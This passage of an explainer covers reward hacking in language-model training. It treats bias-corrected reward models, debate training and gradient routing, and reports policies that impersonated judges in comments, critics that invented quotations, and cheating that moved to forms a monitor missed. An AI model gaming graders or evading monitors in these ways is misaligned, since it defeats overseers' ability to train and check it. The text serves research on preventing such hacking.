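A developer can instead teach the grader that a feature doesn't make an answer better. Bharadwaj and colleagues, whose tests of length and structure appear earlier, started with human comparisons in which neither answer had a given feature, such as vagueness or jargon. They used GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward model on pairs in which the original preferred answer was labeled better than the rewritten one, mixed with ordinary comparisons.

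Averaged over five biases, the reward models disagreed with most human raters on 32.5% of test pairs, down from 39.4%. Scores on RewardBench, a general test, barely changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

The method overcorrects because the feature always appears in the losing answer, so the reward model learns to penalise it without learning how much. Before retraining, the models ranked answers with lists higher about as often as people did, and ranked flattering answers higher less often than people did, so any further penalty moved them away from human preferences. Adding pairs in which the better answer has the feature might prevent this. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a policy against the retrained models.

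The list of biases doesn't have to be fixed in advance. He et al. take the features their trained explainer proposes, keep those that seem unrelated to quality, and add them to rejected answers. They then check that the preferred answer is still better before retraining the reward model. They report less reward hacking on bias benchmarks and little loss of general judging ability.

Judges that write out their reasoning can go through similar training. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), the judge first imitates a teacher model's reasoning about bias, then learns through GRPO to pick the better answer in pairs where a biasing feature has been added. This makes the judge a policy too, so it could also learn a shortcut. If the feature always appeared in the worse answer, the judge could earn full reward by rejecting whichever answer had it.

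Retraining also covers only the exploits in the new data. The judges retrained on empty strings, described earlier, still accepted other strings that a later search found.

### Giving the policy an opponent

All these repairs are finished before training begins, but the policy keeps changing during training. Debate adds an opponent that changes with it. In the Google DeepMind study *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of about the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed.

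One copy of the policy, the generator, writes a solution. Another copy, the critic, reads it and writes a short argument that the solution is wrong. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six votes favour the generator, it gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. Both copies share weights, so the model learns both roles at once. After training, developers use only the generator's solutions.

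The critic changes which solutions the generator is rewarded for writing. As an invented example, suppose that a judge working alone accepts 90% of correct solutions and 70% of wrong ones that sound authoritative. Being correct then raises the chance of acceptance by only 20 percentage points, and sounding authoritative may be easier to learn. If a critic points out the errors, acceptance might fall to 85% for correct solutions and 20% for wrong ones, which widens the gap to 65 points. The critic also gets more reward for attacking whatever trick the generator currently relies on, so an exploit tends to bring the generator less reward as it spreads.

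Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising even after its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and began to fall. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers instead of the judge's verdicts reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The stability probably matters more than the extra two points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

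Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that a single policy trained on the judge's rewards learned to hack the judge in every set-up they tried. In the main experiment, it learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The generator trained with a critic did not develop these behaviors, although it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

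Simpler changes to the procedure did not help. Showing the judge two solutions to compare led to faster hacking, and asking for numbered steps lowered peak accuracy. Debate with a frozen critic did no better than the judge alone, which suggests the critic has to improve along with the generator.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to under 50 words. Hacking came sooner, but letting the generator reply to the critic brought accuracy close to what the normal judge produced with a critique alone. The normal judge gained nothing from this extra turn.

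### When the critic fools the judge

The critic also trains against a fallible judge, so it can learn its own exploits. In early experiments without a word limit, critiques grew long, the critic won on almost every problem and the generator's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to this by default. They prevented it by penalising critiques longer than a limit of 50 to 150 words, but the limit also leaves less room to explain a subtle error.

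The critic was still dishonest under the limit. It used bold type and capital letters, and claimed catastrophic flaws. Against the weakened judge, it invented quotations from the generator's solution. In some runs, its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because its reward depended only on the generator losing. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a lawyer who must argue one side. They accept some dishonesty from it as long as the generator's solutions improve.

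Another experiment suggests that the judge limits what critiques can achieve. Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when it was rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when it was rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. They also describe a similar study by Wells and colleagues, in which the generator became more accurate but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. That study used easier problems, which its policy had almost mastered at the start.

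Debate is also slower than ordinary training. Kenton and colleagues used a quarter of the usual learning rate to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the generator. All their results come from mathematics problems with a single correct answer. On essays or advice, a judge may find it harder to tell a sound objection from a merely persuasive one, and there would be no answer key to check the outcome against.

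### Choosing a grader for training

If no repair is good enough, a developer can choose a different grader or prompt the current one differently. Accuracy can be a misleading criterion for this choice. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen policies on medical and science questions using rubric judges, which gave either a true-or-false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10 for each criterion. The researchers measured the judges' accuracy against a majority vote of three stronger models, and used one of the three, gpt-oss-120b, to score the trained policies.

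Ratings led to better policies than true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight where gpt-oss-20b was the judge, even though that judge's ratings were less accurate than its verdicts in all four settings. Ratings probably worked better because they produce fewer ties. With three equally weighted criteria, ratings allow 31 different scores, while true-or-false verdicts allow only four and so must produce ties in a group of eight answers. GRPO learns only from score differences within a group, so a policy can learn more from a slightly less accurate judge if that judge gives the answers different scores.

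Finer scores could also let small biases affect training. A little self-praise might not change a true-or-false verdict, but it could raise a rating from 7 to 8. If the answers in a group are otherwise tied, GRPO turns that one point into a large advantage. Zhang and colleagues did not test for this. Their evaluator belongs to the same family as gpt-oss-20b, so the two may share biases. Many of the differences between policies were also small.

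In 12 of 16 settings, counting ties, policies did best when the judge gave its verdict before its critique. When a weak judge writes a mistaken critique first, the mistake may carry over into its verdict. Judges that solve a problem before looking at the policy's answer also write before giving a verdict, and they do well, but they write an independent solution rather than comments on the answer under review.

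Grading all the criteria in one call saves money, but it led to better policies in only 6 of 16 comparisons. It lowered the judges' accuracy in 7 of 8 settings and produced more groups in which every answer got the same score. It also made the smaller judge more lenient, especially on criteria in the early and middle parts of the rubric.

These results support choosing a grader by training a policy against each candidate and using a gold check to compare the resulting policies. A short trial can miss exploits that appear late, such as the formatting exploit against GPT-4o, which took about 400 steps to emerge. A developer who can't run full-length trials could also calculate the exposure of each known exploit under each candidate grader.

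## How fixing one bias can shift the policy to another

Removing a bias from a grader can still make the policy worse, because training keeps reinforcing whatever else raises the score. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the exploit a policy was moving toward, another soon replaced it. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) study this problem for biases such as length. They use the term "bias substitution" for cases when removing one bias from the reward shifts the policy to another.

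### A length penalty that led to overconfidence

In their main experiment, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps on UltraFeedback, a collection of general prompts. The grader was a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters, and they subtracted a penalty for length from its score:

reward = reward model's score − λ × (tokens in the answer ÷ 100)

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four policies at each value, with different random seeds. These are the averages at the two ends of the range:

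| Measure | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| length of answers (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| confidence the policy states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC of stated confidence for telling right answers from wrong | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| accuracy on TriviaQA (trivia questions, free answers) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, did not change. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called the penalty a success. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty must have caused the damage. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

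Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the pressure to write long answers turned into pressure to sound confident. Reward models tend to score hedged answers lower, as the tests in the previous section showed. But the length penalty also discourages hedging directly. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" takes about nine tokens, which lower the reward by 0.72 points at λ = 8, so a policy might drop the phrase even if it didn't affect the reward model's score. The experiment doesn't separate these two causes.

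The policy became overconfident mainly because its accuracy fell by 15 points, while its stated confidence rose by 4. Perhaps it wrote down less of what it knew before settling on an answer. That would matter less on MMLU, where it only has to choose an option.

### How two features become linked

An invented example shows how a correction can change a feature that it never touches. Suppose that a policy's long answers usually hedge. Of its answers, 40% are long and hedged, 40% short and confident, 10% long and confident, and 10% short and hedged. The grader adds 0.5 for length and 0.5 for confidence, β is 0.5, and nothing else in the score depends on either feature. At the KL-regularized optimum, each bonus then multiplies an answer's relative probability by e, about 2.7:

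| Effect of length on the score | Long answers | Confident answers |
|---|---|---|
| before training | 50% | 50% |
| bonus of 0.5 (uncorrected) | 61% | 61% |
| none (corrected) | 36% | 73% |
| penalty of 0.5 | 17% | 83% |

The confidence bonus is the same in the last three rows. With the uncorrected grader, the length bonus partly cancels it by favouring answers that mostly hedge. Without the length bonus, nothing offsets the confidence bonus, and a length penalty adds to its effect.

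The result depends on the starting policy. If the four kinds of answer were equally common at first, the correction would leave the share of confident answers at 73%. If long answers were usually confident, with the 40% and 10% shares swapped, the same correction would lower the share of confident answers from 83% to 73%.

In real answers, length can be correlated with sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies by eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had judged all of these posters to be at fault. Replies that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for the model and the post. A length penalty might therefore encourage sycophancy, but it did not clearly do so in the GRPO experiment, which used a different model and different prompts. A correlation like this suggests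 that one bias might replace another but does not establish that it will.

### Success, substitution and overcorrection

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing two trained policies, one trained on the original reward and the other on the corrected reward. They ask whether true quality differs between the two, and whether any unwanted feature other than the corrected one differs:

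| True quality after the correction | Other biases unchanged | Another bias changed |
|---|---|---|
| higher | success | success with a side effect |
| the same | no effect | substitution, harmless so far |
| lower | overcorrection | harmful substitution |

Under this scheme, the length penalty led to harmful substitution. Overcorrection has two causes. The correction may be too strong, which a developer can fix by weakening it. Or the feature may have carried useful information, as length does when a longer answer includes a necessary caveat. In that case, weakening the correction usually doesn't solve the problem. A correction typically has no effect when the policy was hardly exploiting the bias before.

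The scheme counts any change in another bias as a side effect, even an improvement. For example, a length correction that also made answers less overconfident would count as a success with a side effect. Reports of such changes should therefore specify whether the other bias increased or decreased.

The outcome can also depend on the data the developer used to estimate the correction. A length adjustment based on human ratings may differ from one based on a language model's ratings, so the same grader and policy could produce different outcomes.

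### Why a fixed test set can't tell them apart

Developers usually check a corrected grader on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score from such a set can always distinguish a successful correction from substitution or overcorrection, even given the true quality of every answer.

The proof constructs four cases that have the same grader, correction and test set and differ only in the starting policy. The test answers, their features, their true quality and their scores before and after the correction are identical in all four cases, so any statistic calculated from them is identical too. Yet training leads to a different outcome in each case: success, success with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection.

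The invented example works the same way. Suppose padding makes an answer slightly worse and false confidence makes it much worse. Removing the length bonus lowers quality if the policy's long answers usually hedge, but raises quality if length and confidence are independent. The developer can't tell from a test set of other models' answers which kind of policy they are about to train.

The result applies to RewardBench, RM-Bench and similar tests of reward models. It shows that such tests can mislead, but not how often. It also assumes that the test answers don't come from the starting policy. A developer can estimate what training will produce by sampling many answers per prompt from that policy and weighting each one by exp(reward/β). The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that are rare in the sample.

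Tests based on rankings also miss changes in the scale of the scores, which corrections often cause. Doubling every score leaves the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on the KL-regularized optimum as halving β. GRPO cancels a uniform change of scale when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, but methods without that division do not.

The matching positive result is that measurements on the policy-induced distribution, the answers the trained policies produce, are enough. A developer needs the average true quality and the average of each unwanted feature for the policies trained on the original and corrected rewards. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since those quantities define the outcomes. The condition is harder to meet than to prove because measuring true quality requires a gold check. A clean result also rules out substitution only among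 the features on the developer's list.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They suggest using at least two starting policies from different model families. The answers can come from best-of-N selection or a short training run.

### How published corrections fare

To see whether the problem affects published methods, Lamparth and colleagues tested two length corrections on five reward models. One, published by Zeyu Huang and colleagues in 2025, fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the reward. On AlpacaEval, a set of general prompts, this correction cut the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 when answers to all prompts were pooled.

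GRPO and best-of-N compare only answers to the same prompt, and the correction did much worse on those comparisons. Four of the five reward models now favoured shorter answers on AlpacaEval, and in three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before the correction. On GSM8K all five favoured longer answers, four of them more strongly than before. Pooling answers across prompts can hide this because it mixes in differences between prompts. If some prompts call for long answers and also tend to earn high scores, a correction fitted to the pooled data partly corrects for those differences.

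The effects on quality were mixed. Under best-of-N selection, the length-controlled win rate fell for two reward models and rose for two others, and GSM8K accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one. The other method, linear removal (described in the previous section and developed by some of the same researchers), still improved quality for four of the five reward models.

Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases. None reported the evidence needed to establish success. In five, including the two whose methods they had retested, true quality fell in at least one setting. Twelve others found that the optimized policy's answers had improved but did not report what happened to a stated list of other biases. The remaining thirteen did not measure the quality of the optimized policy's answers. None of the 30 measured how confident the policy became, although a length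 penalty is likely to affect confidence. The survey doesn't show that these corrections failed, and the twelve with better answers may well have succeeded.

### Copying in place of invention

Substitution can be much more drastic in retrieval-augmented generation, where a model answers questions using passages found by a search. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained Qwen3.5-9B with a common reward for this task, the share of an answer's sentences that a checker model finds supported by the passages. The reward is meant to discourage invented claims, but a sentence copied from a passage is almost certain to count as supported. Before this training, the checker rejected sentences the model wrote in its own words 3.7 times as often as sentences it copied.

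Pham and colleagues compared plain GRPO with two defences, a KL penalty and a penalty for copying. They counted a sentence as empty if the checker accepted it from the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. These are the results on ASQA, a set of questions that call for long answers:

| Training | Reward | Copied text | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Correct answers |
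|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| with copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

The copy penalty reduced copying, but the policy refused most questions and filled its answers with empty sentences. This was another case of harmful substitution, because the policy gave fewer correct answers than the one trained without a penalty. The KL penalty held copying at its original level and did far less damage, although the policy refused more than twice as often as the untrained model.

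The classification also leaves out how the corrected policy compares with the untrained model. Compared with plain GRPO, the KL penalty raised the share of correct answers from 27.6% to 41.8% and increased refusals, so it would count as a success with a side effect. But the untrained model scored 45.5%, so training as a whole still made the model worse. A developer needs to check for this as well when judging a correction.

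Pham and colleagues' own remedy changes what earns the reward instead of adding a penalty. A sentence earns credit only if the model wrote it rather than copied it, it says more than the question does, and the passages support it. The method also compares sentences instead of whole answers. Under ordinary GRPO, every sentence shares its answer's advantage, so training reinforced copied sentences almost as often as supported sentences the model had written itself (72.0% versus 75.5% of those whose probability changed).

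In tests on four models and five sets of questions, the new reward reduced the error rate among the models' own sentences by a median of 38% and increased the number of supported ones by a median of 46%. Copying, refusals and empty sentences did not increase beyond the limits set for them, and answers did not become much shorter. However, two judges comparing whole answers rated them only about as good as the untrained model's. The definition of copying relies on word-for-word matches, so a close paraphrase could still earn credit.

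A penalty on one feature can increase an exploit it was not meant to affect. In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained policies for the same kind of task using measures of word overlap as stand-ins for the criteria of judges that have no reference answer. Nagori tested a format penalty and a cleaning step separately and together, with six matched random seeds. With cleaning alone, the rate of verbatim copying was 0.27. Adding the format penalty raised it to 0.99. The reward came from word counts, not a model, but a judge would probably have missed the problem too, since copied passages look faithful to their source.

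The copied text often replaced the answer. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, policies trained with the standard version of the method stated the correct answer 21% of the time, compared with 51% for the untrained model. Across twelve retrained policies, those that copied more were less accurate (correlation −0.74). When a policy stated its answer before it began copying, the copied text only added clutter. Another exploit, repeating the question inside tags, did not reduce accuracy.

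RAGAS Faithfulness, an automatic measure of whether the passages support an answer, returned no score for 28–41% of answers from policies that copied heavily, compared with 4–7% of the untrained model's answers. An average over the scored answers therefore leaves out many of the ones a developer most needs to see.

### Removing an exploit without penalizing it

A developer can also run a monitor during training and lower the reward of any answer it flags as an exploit, but this can teach the policy exploits that the monitor doesn't detect. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem with a very small model that answered questions such as what colour a banana is. A correct answer earned 1 point, and each use of "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed" earned another 0.1. The monitor recognized all of these words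 except "indeed". When the researchers penalized flagged answers, the policy learned to write "indeed" consistently.

They found the same pattern when Qwen3-8B played Countdown-Code, the arithmetic game described earlier. The monitor could detect only one kind of cheating. With a penalty for detected cheating, the policy stopped using that kind but cheated another way in about 26% of its answers. A developer who relied on the monitor would have concluded that the policy no longer cheated.

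Their alternative, GRAFT, leaves the rewards of flagged answers unchanged. It freezes the model's original weights and adds two groups of new neurons to every layer, a permanent group and a temporary one that the researchers delete after training. The policy uses both groups when it writes answers for training. An unflagged answer updates both groups, while a flagged answer updates only the temporary group, at double strength. Meanwhile, the researchers train the permanent group by itself on similar tasks that have no loophole.

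Because a detected exploit earns as much as an undetected one, the policy gains nothing by switching between them. In the arithmetic game, it used the detectable kind of cheating in up to 38% of its answers during training, and the other kinds never became more common. Deleting the neurons brought cheating of every kind close to zero. In a version of the game where cheating was impossible, the finished model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's. When every answer updated both groups, the cheating rate after deletion was about 22%, so the near-zero rate depended on directing the updates.

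Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, a post about the method, that they tested only small models and simple monitors. Deletion also doesn't always stop the unwanted behaviour entirely. In the arithmetic game, the model cheated by tampering with a program. A monitor can classify tampering as present or absent, but padding is a matter of degree. If the monitor flagged most answers for padding, the neurons meant to be kept would have little to learn from, and if it flagged few, they would learn to pad.

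### Measuring the bias map again

A bias map made before training describes how the grader responds to one set of answers. Each correction changes the answers the policy writes next, which is a reason to measure the grader's biases again. Evidence on monitors supports this. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that a monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it worked during training.

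A developer can estimate where a small correction will push the policy before training again. The covariance result for weak optimization implies:

change in another feature's rate ≈ −(bonus removed ÷ β) × covariance of that feature with the corrected one

A bias map can supply the size of the bonus, but the covariance has to come from the answers of the policy trained on the uncorrected reward, because the angle between two bias directions in the grader doesn't show how often the policy produces both features together. In the invented example, the covariance is −0.12 and the bonus divided by β is 1, so the formula predicts that confident answers will become 12 percentage points more common. The exact increase is 12.5 points.

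After training against the corrected grader, the developer should count the mapped features in the new policy's answers and measure their effects on the score again, including the bias that the correction targeted. If the correction subtracts the average effect of length on a test set, length will always have no average effect on that set, even if the grader still strongly favours or penalizes length in the new policy's answers.
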